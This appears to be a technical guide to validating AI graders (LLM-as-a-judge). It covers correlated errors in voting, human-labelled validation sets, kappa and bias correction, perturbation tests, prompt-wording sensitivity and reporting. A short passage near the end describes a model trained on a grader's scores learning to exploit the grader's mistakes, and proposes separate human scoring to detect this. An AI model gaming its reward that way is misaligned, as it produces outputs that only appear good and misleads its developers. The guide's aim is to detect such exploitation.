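Voting works well when errors are independent. If each of three independent verdicts has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. But a grader that misunderstands the label rule will probably make the same mistake every time, as Deng and colleagues' repeated runs suggest.

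Using different models helps less than it might seem, because they tend to share errors. The best three-model vote that Laddha and colleagues found was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. They explain this with a formula for how much random error remains when K graders vote, as a share of one grader's:

remaining share = [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

When several graders' scores are averaged, the share of a single grader's error variance that remains depends on ρ, the correlation between the graders' errors. With three graders, the share is 0.33 if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) but 0.83 if ρ is 0.75. With 100 graders and ρ at 0.75, the share is still about 0.75. Liu and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.71 among three graders and 0.78 among six in their JudgeMoE experiments. Repeated runs of one model probably share even more of their errors, since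 the model and the prompt are the same.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the grader can't correct a wrong reference answer or a poorly defined boundary between labels. Repeated runs are more useful for finding answers that the grader labels inconsistently, as Haas and colleagues did before they revised the SimpleQA prompt. If three runs give an answer three different labels, there is no majority, so a person should grade the answer and check whether the rubric covers the case.

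## Checking the grader against human labels

Developers need labels from people to check whether a grader is right, because repeated runs show only whether it is consistent. They measure the grader's errors on a *validation set*, a collection of answers that people have labelled.

### Building a validation set

The human-labelled answers should come from the systems and topics that the grader will assess, because error rates can differ greatly between topics. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model grader checked whether items that other models recommended were in a catalogue. Its error rate was 2.3% for films from MovieLens, 7.5% for businesses from Yelp and 21.8% for products from Amazon.

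A random sample may contain few answers with a rare label, so the developer should add more of them. The human labels aren't known in advance, but the grader's verdicts are a good enough guide for choosing answers. The sample then no longer has the same mix as the full set, so the totals need weights. If a grader passes 900 of 1,000 answers, and people label 100 of the passes and all 100 failures, each labeled pass counts as nine answers and each labeled failure as one.

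| Grader's verdict | All answers | Labelled | Same label from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 100 | 95 |
| Incorrect | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Agreement in the labelled sample is 175/200, or 87.5%. Across all 1,000 answers it is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%, or 93.5%.

The set should also include near-misses, such as "9 November 1989, on orders from Moscow", which test the boundaries between labels. If the developer picks these by hand, it is unknown how common they are among ordinary answers, so the results on them should be reported separately.

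At least two people should label each answer, using the same rubric and reference answer as the grader. They should work without seeing each other's labels, the grader's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the answer. Training the annotators also helps. Those for *Judge's Verdict* studied model examples and then completed a pilot of 350 tasks. Supervisors checked every pilot task, and annotators needed 80% accuracy to continue.

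If people almost always agree on a sample of answers, one label per answer may be enough for the rest. For *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), three people labelled 1,200 answers to trivia questions and agreed with the majority label 98.5% of the time on average. After that, only one person labelled each answer.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure on a harder task, judging whether chatbots respond safely to users with psychosis. They wrote seven yes-or-no criteria with clinicians, tried them on three sample messages, and rewrote the definitions that raters applied inconsistently. Two people then independently judged 64 responses to 16 other messages, with a kappa of 0.80, and settled their disagreements by reviewing the cases together. Three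 model graders had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the agreed labels. None of the three had written any of the responses, so a grader could not favour its own work.

The developer should tune the prompt on one part of the labelled set and measure the grader on another. Otherwise, the chosen prompt will look better than it is. Suppose seven prompts would each agree with people 88% of the time in the long run. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the seven on a sample of 100 answers would show about 92% agreement on average, just by luck. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. The developer should also keep all answers to one question in the same part, because a prompt tuned on some of them may do unusually well on the rest.

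### How many answers to label

If a is the share of answers on which the grader and people agree, and n is the number of labelled answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √[a(1 − a) / n]

With 88% agreement, this gives:

| Labelled answers | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A test on 100 answers can show that a grader is usable, but it can't reliably distinguish a prompt with 88% agreement from one with 91%.

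The margin of error is wider for rare labels. If 10% of 400 answers are wrong, only 40 answers can be used to measure how often the grader catches wrong ones. If it catches 32 of them, its catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent. Reese and colleagues' two raters each made 448 judgments, but these covered only 64 responses to 16 messages. A rater or grader that misreads one message may get many of the judgments about it wrong, so the true margin is wider than the formula gives for 448 judgments.

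### Agreement, kappa and bias

A grader can have a high agreement rate and still have a large bias, as a test of legal question answering shows. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), Chae, Yeom and colleagues asked models about South Korean fire-safety regulations and had GPT-4o compare each answer with an official one. To check the grader, two of the researchers labelled GPT-4o's own answers to the questions, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.88. The table compares the grader's verdicts with the human labels, as percentages of all the answers.

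| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The grader and people agreed on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of the answers. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If the grader passed 62.1% of answers and people passed 72.0%, with no connection between the two, both would pass 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of answers and both would fail 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6%. Chance agreement is therefore 55.3%, and kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the grader achieved:

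kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74

Thakur and colleagues prefer Scott's pi, a related measure that calculates chance agreement from the two raters' average pass rate. Here it is also 0.74.

Neither figure shows the direction of the errors. The grader passed 62.1% of the answers and people passed 72.0%, so the grader's score was almost ten points too low. In nearly all its errors, the grader failed a correct answer.

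The catalogue grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 errors (8 false positives and 16 false negatives). These partly cancelled, so its overall rate was only 4 points off. Those figures imply about 200 items and 88% agreement. The legal test had the same agreement but more than twice the bias.

Chae and colleagues read the disagreements to find out why their grader was so strict. In many cases, the official answer was short and the grader penalised the model's answer for adding more specific details. The prompt may have contributed, because it called for a single verdict on whether an answer was both factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive", and defined neither term. An obvious change to test would be a rule like SimpleQA's, which doesn't penalise extra detail unless it contradicts the reference.

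Whether such a bias matters depends on how the developer will use the scores. Thakur and colleagues found that some graders with more than 90% human agreement still gave models scores more than 10 points away from the human ones. But Mistral 7B, with a Scott's pi of only 0.66, ranked nine models almost exactly as people did. A grader that is equally strict with every system can rank them correctly even if every score is wrong. The graders in the study are now old, but this is true of any grader.

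### Correcting a biased pass rate

If the developer knows how often the grader makes each kind of error, it is possible to correct the pass rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it fails. In the legal test:

- sensitivity = 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85
- specificity = 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.968

Let θ be the true share of right answers and p the share that the grader passes. The grader passes most of the right answers and a few of the wrong ones:

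p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the same grader passes 50% of a new system's answers, the corrected rate is (0.5 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.468 / 0.818, or about 57%. As a check, if 572 of 1,000 answers are right, the grader passes 486 of them and 14 of the 428 wrong ones, for a total of 500, or 50%.

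The size of the bias depends on the system's accuracy. This grader passes about 77% of answers from a system that is right 90% of the time, and about 69% from one that is right 80% of the time. The grader shrinks the true gap of 10 points to 8.2 because it multiplies differences between systems by 0.818, the denominator of the correction.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction from a 1978 method for imperfect diagnostic tests and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity as well as in the pass rate. For 2,000 new answers with a raw pass rate of 50%, the formula gives an interval of about 53% to 61% if the error rates come from 400 labelled answers with the same mix as in the legal test. With 100 labelled answers, the interval is about 48% to 65%, which includes the raw 50%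 and so cannot show that the raw score was biased.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this by having Gemma 4 31B grade two models' answers to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Fiedler measured the grader's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that marks right and wrong answers as correct equally often.

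| Subject | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

One set of error rates could plausibly serve for both models in mathematics but not in biology, where one comparison that used shared error rates ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small. With a denominator of 0.18, an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of more than five points in the result.

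Sometimes the corrected value is impossible. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied error rates from a full benchmark of paired answers to easier parts of it, and 30 of the 35 corrected values exceeded 100%. In the catalogue study, only three of the labelled MovieLens items were missing from the catalogue, too few to estimate specificity, and three of the four corrected values for that catalogue fell below zero.

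Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them. In its simplest form:

estimate = human pass rate on labelled answers + (grader's pass rate on all answers − grader's pass rate on labelled answers)

Suppose people pass 60% of a labelled sample, and the grader passes 52% of the same sample but 50% of all the system's answers. The estimated share of all answers that people would pass is 60 + (50 − 52), or 58%. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method performed better than the correction formula when the grader was weak.

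Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that this alternative can be biased when the share of right answers differs between the labelled answers and the new ones. The correction formula avoids this bias, provided the error rates stay the same. Both methods are safest when people label a random sample of each system's answers. This takes more labelling than reusing one validation set, but the developer needs some labels from each system anyway to check whether the error rates stay the same. In the legal test, people labelled only GPT-4o's answers, so it is unclear whether the correction would work for the four smaller models that the same grader assessed.

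### Why correlation is not enough

Researchers often report the correlation between a grader's scores and human scores. Correlation measures only whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it misses a constant bias, as Kendall's tau does.

In *Judge's Verdict*, 54 graders and three human annotators scored the same answers against references, giving 0 for a failed answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a full one. Of the graders, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The study then compared each grader's kappa with the average kappa between human annotators, 0.801. Only 27 of the 36 were close to that level or above it. GPT-4o fell short, with a kappa of 0.728 despite a correlation of 0.818.

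The cut-off for "close to the human level" was one standard deviation below the human average, and that standard deviation came from only three people, compared in pairs. A small change in how they labelled could therefore change whether a grader passed. The grader's kappa is more informative than whether it passed.

### Choosing a prompt when most answers are right

Plain accuracy can also mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* when they chose grader prompts for a benchmark of long responses based on documents. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. They tested seven prompts with each of three graders on 402 human-labelled responses, about 87% of which were fully supported.

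The table compares a prompt based on SimpleQA's with the one that Jacovi and colleagues chose for each grader. All figures are percentages.

| Grader and prompt | Accuracy | Unsupported responses passed | Supported responses failed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SimpleQA | 85.22 | 88.71 | 1.45 | 55.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chosen | 83.50 | 45.16 | 11.34 | 70.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SimpleQA | 84.73 | 93.55 | 1.16 | 51.54 |
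| Gemini 1.5 Pro, chosen | 86.95 | 56.45 | 5.23 | 71.47 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 83.74 | 98.39 | 1.45 | 47.04 |
| GPT-4o, chosen | 80.54 | 32.26 | 17.15 | 69.68 |

With the SimpleQA prompt, all three graders were about 84% to 85% accurate but passed nearly every unsupported response. A program that passed everything would have been about as accurate. Jacovi and colleagues therefore chose prompts by macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported responses equal weight. With the chosen prompts, Claude and GPT-4o were less accurate but caught many more unsupported responses.

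The chosen prompts all had the grader examine the response sentence by sentence. Gemini and GPT-4o did best with a version that had them label each sentence and quote the supporting passage from the document. Claude's macro-F1 with that version was only 56.04, so a prompt that works for one grader needs retesting before it is used with another.

Even with the chosen prompts, 32% to 56% of the unsupported responses passed. These rates are based on only 50 to 60 unsupported responses, so each has a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points. They may also be slightly too low, because Jacovi and colleagues used the same 402 responses to choose the prompts and to report their performance.

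### Does the FACTS eligibility step separate relevance from support?

A response can avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing. If a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, a model might reply only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. That reply doesn't answer the question, even though the document supports it. FACTS therefore has a separate step that disqualifies responses with major failures to follow the user's request.

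Each grader receives a separate request to judge whether the response does what the user asked. The prompt that Jacovi and colleagues chose for this step includes the user's request but not the document, so the grader can't check claims against the document. However, the prompt doesn't tell the grader to ignore accuracy, so a grader could still penalise an error that it recognises from its own knowledge. The prompt also covers every instruction in the user's request, including format, so it tests more than relevance.

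The final score merges the two qualities again, because it counts every disqualified response as inaccurate. Under this rule, answer D to the Berlin Wall question would get the same result as answer C, even if the document supported everything in D. Jacovi and colleagues reduce the confusion by publishing the scores before and after disqualification. Disqualification lowered scores by 1 to 5 points and swapped the top two models, which were less than a point apart both before and after.

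The eligibility graders were also much weaker than the design suggests. With the chosen prompts, they were 67% to 70% accurate on 450 labelled responses. The published error rates imply that two-thirds of these responses had the same label, so always choosing that label would have scored 67%. The graders' kappas were only about 0.16 to 0.23. FACTS disqualifies a response only when all three graders find a major problem, which reduces wrongful disqualifications but lets more evasive responses through. A relevance step needs its own validation, even when the accuracy grader performs well.

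### Validating each criterion

A grader can have high overall agreement with human labels and still judge one criterion badly. If a grader matches people on 98% of dates and 82% of causes in answers about the Berlin Wall, its 90% average doesn't show that it is weaker on causes.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) examined 103 criteria, including eight total scores, on 631 German texts by students of economics and medicine. Two to five people had rated each text, but nobody had settled their disagreements, so there was no agreed label to compare with a grader's. Instead, Baumartz and colleagues replaced one person's ratings with a model's and checked whether agreement within the group fell. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two raters and for missing ratings.

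Baumartz and colleagues found that for 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a person without lowering agreement. This is a best-case result, because they picked the best combination for each criterion after seeing the results. Only 14.6% of all the replacements they tried maintained or raised agreement.

Agreement is also easier to maintain when it starts low. For one economics task, the human raters' alpha on whether a text reached a clear conclusion was 0.035, barely above chance, compared with 0.535 on the same criterion in another task. Replacing a person who often disagrees with the others with a mediocre model can still raise the group's agreement. We therefore can't conclude that a model graded correctly on all 91 criteria.

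The study's more useful finding for someone building a grader is that the best prompt varied by subject. Prompts that included a transcript of the raters' training did well on economics, while prompts that asked about one criterion at a time did well on medicine. Baumartz and colleagues recommend checking a grader against human raters for each task and each criterion before using it.

Their data also show that alpha or kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree. In one task, raters judged whether each student had made a serious attempt. They all agreed on 93% of the texts, but alpha was only 0.15. Nearly all the students had made a serious attempt, so chance agreement was very high, and a few disagreements were enough to lower alpha. Publishing the full table of verdicts with kappa lets readers see when this has happened.

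### When people disagree

Some disagreements between human raters come from slips, such as overlooking a date in a long answer, and a second look settles them. Others come from a gap in the rubric. Suppose an answer dates the opening of the Berlin Wall to "the night of 9–10 November 1989" and gives the right cause. One person may label it Correct and another Partially Correct, because the rubric doesn't specify whether a range that includes the right date is good enough. The developer should add a rule, give it to both the grader and the raters, and relabel every answer it affects.

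People may still disagree on criteria such as persuasiveness after reading the same clear rubric. Forcing a consensus would then make the labels look more certain than they are. It is better to keep each person's original label and report the grader's agreement with the labels separately for answers where people agreed and answers where they didn't. If the developer needs a number for each answer, the target can be the share of people who passed it.

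Agreement between people is the natural baseline for a grader, but a good grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two people agree on 90% of yes-or-no labels, and each makes independent errors at the same rate. That rate must be about 5.3%, because 0.947² + 0.053² is 0.90. A perfect grader would then agree with each person about 94.7% of the time, compared with 90% between the two people.

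This may explain why four graders in *Judge's Verdict* agreed with people distinctly more than people agreed with one another. The study also suggests that such graders may instead follow the majority view and miss distinctions that some people had good reason to make. Its data can't show which explanation is right.

Comparing the grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other shows how much a better prompt could improve the grader. In the legal test, kappa was 0.88 between the two people and 0.74 between the grader and people, so human disagreement doesn't explain most of the grader's errors. In the psychosis study, the best grader's 0.75 was close to the human raters' 0.80, so clearer criteria might help more than another prompt.

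People can also agree on a wrong label, especially when they share a misreading of the rubric or lack specialist knowledge. A developer who reviews the cases where the grader and people differ will usually find some mistakes in the human labels. Correcting only those labels inflates the grader's score, because the corrections can add agreements but never remove any. The review should therefore include a random sample of cases where the grader and people agreed, with the grader's verdicts hidden from the reviewer.

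## Testing the grader by changing its inputs

A grader can agree with people on a validation set for the wrong reason. Suppose the right answers in the set also happen to be long. A grader that rewards length would then agree with people almost as often as one that checks the facts, and the problem would appear only when a system gave long, wrong answers.

A developer can find such weaknesses by changing an input in a way that has a known effect on the right grade. For example, if people have labelled answer A Correct, changing 1989 to 1988 makes it Incorrect, so nobody has to label the new version. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The table shows what should happen to answer A's grades under the accuracy labels and the relevance prompt described above.

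| Change to answer A | Accuracy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Add blank lines or indentation | Stays Correct | Stays Full |
| Say the same thing in other words | Stays Correct | Stays Full |
| Add the text of answer D | Stays Correct | Stays Full |
| Remove the reason | Falls to Partially Correct | Falls to Partial |
| Change 1989 to 1988 | Falls to Incorrect | Stays Full |

How a change should affect the grade depends on the criterion. For example, adding answer D should lower a grade for concision. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, therefore had a model design separate tests for each criterion. Other models then checked whether each test suited the criterion, whether the new text made the intended change, and whether the expected effect applied to it. For faithfulness to a source, these tests' ranking of 11 graders had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from human labels, compared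 with 0.10 for a fixed set of general-purpose tests.

That fixed set came from Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, another RAND project. They had tried it on four graders, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The graders did fairly well on yes-or-no safety judgments but badly on essays scored from 1 to 6. Each essay test used ten essays, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only four of the paraphrased ones. A score one point off counted as a complete failure, but the graders' average error on the essays was less than half a point.

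### Making good answers worse step by step

A grader that notices one large error may still miss differences between slightly wrong and very wrong answers. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a reference answer of a few sentences. A model paraphrased each reference, and a program marked the facts that could be changed. The model then replaced them with plausible errors in four rounds, keeping the earlier errors each time. This gave five versions of every answer, from fully right to mostly wrong.

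One question asks who the United States won its independence from. The reference describes Independence Day.

| Version | New errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 4 July becomes 5 August |
| 2 | 1776 becomes 1781, and "two days earlier" becomes "several days earlier" |
| 3 | The federal holiday becomes an unofficial event, among other changes |
| 4 | British rule becomes Spanish rule, among other changes |

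To check the errors, a human expert wrote a second set of versions for 20 of the questions. Two evaluators compared the two sets without knowing which was which and usually had no clear preference.

Six open models then scored each version from 1 to 5 against the reference. Gharsallah and colleagues also tested methods that split the answer and the reference into claims and compare them. The table shows Kendall's tau between each version's number and its score. Scores should fall as errors accumulate, so a perfect grader would get −1.

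| Method | Model | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| One score from a prompt | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.70 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.72 |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.76 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | −0.79 |
| | Phi-4 14B | −0.81 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 |
| Comparing claims | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 |
| | GPT-4o mini (RAGAS) | −0.95 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | −0.96 |

Comparing claims did better even with the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. But the test favours this method, because each version is defined by how many facts have changed, which is close to what a count of matching claims measures. In the Independence Day example, versions 1 to 3 still include the fact that the country left British rule, so they answer the question correctly. A grader that scores mainly on whether the question is answered correctly could reasonably give the five versions 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1. Those scores have a tau of only −0.84 by the formula given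 earlier.

The models are also old, and none is a reasoning model, so the design is more useful to a developer than the ranking of methods.

For the Berlin Wall question, the developer should choose errors that match the rubric. Here each version keeps the errors of the one before.

| Version | New error | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Correct |
| 1 | The official becomes an American reporter | Partially Correct |
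| 2 | 1989 becomes 1988 | Incorrect |
| 3 | The mistaken announcement becomes an order from Moscow | Incorrect |

Grading four versions of an answer to each of fifty questions takes 200 requests. A person should read the altered answers before grading, because the model that alters them sometimes leaves the meaning unchanged. The developer can then count how often a label rises as errors are added, and how often it fails to fall when it should.

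The set also needs harmless edits of about the same size, such as "party spokesman" for "official". Without them, a grader that penalises every departure from the reference's wording would do well on the test. Gharsallah and colleagues did not include such edits.

### Rewording the prompt

The grading prompt is an input too, and rewording it without changing its meaning should not change the verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 25 graders with 880 items. In one pair of prompts, the first asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second asks whether it is "accurate". Both require a yes or no answer.

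Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore repeated each request and measured the agreement lost to rewording:

loss = agreement between two runs of one prompt − agreement between two wordings

When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries, it gave the same score in 99.8% of repeats but only 79.2% of rewordings, a loss of 20.6 percentage points. The table shows the average loss on each task.

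| Task | Possible verdicts | Items | Average loss, in points | Reliably more than 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 250 | 18.1 | Yes |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 250 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Which of two responses people prefer | A or B | 130 | 4.5 | Not established |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | A or B | 250 | 3.4 | Not established |

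Models from one company tend to behave alike, so 25 graders provide less evidence than 25 unrelated ones would. The last column accounts for this. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose the two-point threshold after seeing the first results. They withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark because its items had faults, and these figures replace the old ones.

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged scores of 1 to 3 into one label and scores of 4 and 5 into another, the average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4, which is another reason to use few labels.

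A small loss can be misleading if the grader is already inconsistent. Running Haiku through an agent program instead of calling it directly cut its coherence loss from 20.6 points to 12.4. But it also made the grader less stable, as agreement between repeats fell to 68.4% and agreement between wordings fell to 56.0%. The developer should report both kinds of agreement and measure them in the software that will run the grader.

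JudgeSense used short prompts with no reference answer, so its figures may not apply to a detailed, reference-based prompt. It also included no OpenAI models. A developer can run the same test on a prompt of any length, but the main difficulty is rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. For example, replacing "agrees with the reference" with "does not contradict the reference" would change how answer B is graded, because B omits the reason without contradicting it.

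Suppose the developer grades 200 answers twice with the original prompt and once with a reworded one. The two original runs agree on 194 answers (97%), and the original and reworded prompts agree on 180 (90%), which is seven percentage points lower. The direction of the 20 changes also matters, because the share of answers graded Correct rises by ten percentage points if they all go from Partially Correct to Correct but stays the same if equal numbers go each way.

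Like repeated runs, rewordings test whether a grader is consistent, not whether it is right.

### Why agreement among graders is not validation

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested how far agreement among several graders is evidence that they are right, which matters when human labels are scarce. They collected 5,003 judgments from each grader, each applying one criterion to one text. The texts came from seven benchmarks with human labels, which they divided into nine panels. Seven panels mainly used ordered scales, such as 1 to 5, and two used yes-or-no criteria.

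Three of the graders, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were language models. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were classifiers, which give each permitted label a probability and write no text. The table shows average agreement among Jev and the three language models on the ordered scales, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| Panel | Graders with one another | Graders with human labels | One person with the other people |
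|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FED-Turn (single chatbot replies) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole conversations) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not available |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR-TC (replies in topical chats) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR-PC (replies in personal chats) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

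The graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven panels. This was also true when the Decider replaced Jev. Inconsistent human labels could explain part of this gap, since on four panels the graders matched the labels better than one person matched the others.

Rao and Callison-Burch therefore also checked whether the graders made the same mistakes. They took the 12 errors on each of the seven panels in which Jev was most confident, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The expected rate is based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label, so it already allows for a shared tendency to score too low. For the Decider's most confident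 errors, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%.

Some of these errors may be defensible judgments. On the six panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 sampled errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The graders also read rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch had adapted, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions. If an adapted rubric left out a convention, every grader could make the same error. On ELLIPSE, for instance, 36.3% of the human scores were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the scores from Jev or any of the three language models.

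The results barely changed when the language models judged the whole rubric at once or reasoned for longer, or when more expensive models from the same companies replaced them.

| Condition | Panels where graders agreed more with one another than with people | Jev's confident errors repeated | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion per request | 7 of 7 | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Whole rubric in one request | 7 of 7 | 96.8% | 50.7% |
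| High reasoning effort | 7 of 7 | 97.2% | 51.2% |
| More expensive models | 7 of 7 | 94.8% | 52.0% |

Shared errors limit what a second grader can add. Rao and Callison-Burch found that taking the median verdict of several graders never gave a statistically reliable improvement over the most accurate one. They also simulated cascades in which a classifier kept its confident verdicts and passed the rest to a language model. When that model was one of the cheaper ones, the cascades were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single grader, even with the most favourable confidence threshold.

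Cascades can still save money, because the cheaper language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers. But a developer should measure how often a second grader repeats the first one's errors on human-labelled answers before treating it as an independent check.

### Clarifying a rubric without human labels

Disagreement among graders is more informative than agreement, because it can reveal an unclear rule. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested whether a model could use such disagreements to repair a rubric by itself. The procedure had three steps:

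1. A model split each rubric into separate clauses.
2. Five graders applied every clause to a set of development items, and a program picked the clauses on which they disagreed most.
3. The model rewrote those clauses, using the disputed items and the graders' reasons. Where possible, it added examples on which all five graders had agreed.

On a set of news summaries, the rewritten rubrics raised agreement among the graders (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect, so the procedure had found the clauses that caused disagreement.

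Agreement with human experts didn't detectably improve. Kendall's tau changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). Agreement with experts was slightly higher after rewriting other clauses than after rewriting disputed ones (0.516 against 0.494), though that difference could be due to chance. On sets of medical answers and chatbot replies, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the study's criteria.

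The likely reason is that the model could detect that a clause was ambiguous but not which reading the experts had used. If graders disagree about whether "the night of 9–10 November 1989" gives the right date, a rewritten rule would increase agreement whether it made them all accept the answer or all reject it. Disagreements are a good way to find rules that need work, but a person should decide what the rule ought to be.

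A grader can reach the right decision and still output the wrong verdict. One medical criterion is met only if the response contains no follow-up questions for the user. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it contained such questions, but then marked the criterion as met. Another grader gave the same wrong verdict. Testing every criterion with one clear pass and one clear failure would catch this kind of error.

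### When to validate again

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that a grader validated in one study will work in another. Four changes make new checks necessary.

When switching to a new version of the grader, the developer should regrade the validation set and repeat the other tests, including the one with swapped references, because a newer or more expensive model may be worse at a particular task. When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced each language model with a more expensive one from the same company, accuracy over the nine panels rose by 2.1 points for OpenAI and 3.4 for DeepSeek, but fell by 1.8 for Google, whose more expensive model was also older.

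Companies can also update a model without changing its name. To detect this, the developer can keep 100 answers with their past verdicts and regrade them before each use. If repeated runs usually change 3 verdicts and today's run changes 12, ordinary variation probably isn't the cause.

Even a small edit to a rubric prompt can move the boundary between two labels. After an edit, the developer should rerun the grader on the labelled answers that were not used for tuning, and repeat any test of the edited part. If the relevance prompt changed, for example, the developer should repeat the test that alters one fact.

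A grader validated on one-sentence answers may fail on new types of answer, such as long answers, answers in another language or answers with citations. The old validation set contains none of these, so people need to label a sample of them.

When a grader's scores are used as a training reward, the model becomes more likely to give answers the grader scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Suppose 1% of a model's answers about historical events blame "a misunderstanding among officials", whatever the event, and the grader wrongly accepts them all. A validation set of 200 answers would contain about two of these, which would add only about one percentage point to the measured error rate. But if training rewards such answers, they could become common.

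The developer should have people score new samples of the model's answers at intervals during training and keep those scores out of the reward. If the grader's scores rise while the human scores don't, the model is probably learning to exploit the grader's errors.

### What to publish with a score

Readers can't judge a score without knowing how the grader produced it. Chehbouni and colleagues propose a checklist of 45 questions, divided into five "cards" on the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final grader, and its evaluation. They base the checklist on earlier research and do not test whether it leads to better graders.

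A shorter record covers the main points for a grader of the kind described here. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Comparing four chatbots on two-part history questions. Not validated as a training reward. |
| Prompt | The full text, with the rubric, the examples and one completed request |
| Model | The exact name and version that the provider returned, and the dates of use |
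| Settings | Temperature 0, medium reasoning effort, 4,000-token limit, one retry, separate requests for accuracy and relevance |
| Scoring | Partially Correct earns 0.5. Six of 2,000 answers had no grade and are listed separately. |
| Validation set | 400 answers from the same four chatbots, each labelled by two people (kappa 0.86). 100 were for tuning and 300 for testing. |
| Prompts tried | Five, chosen by macro-F1 on the 100 tuning answers |
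| Stability | 97% agreement between repeats and 94% between two wordings |
| Known failures | Often accepts a vague cause as complete. Not tested on answers longer than 200 words. |

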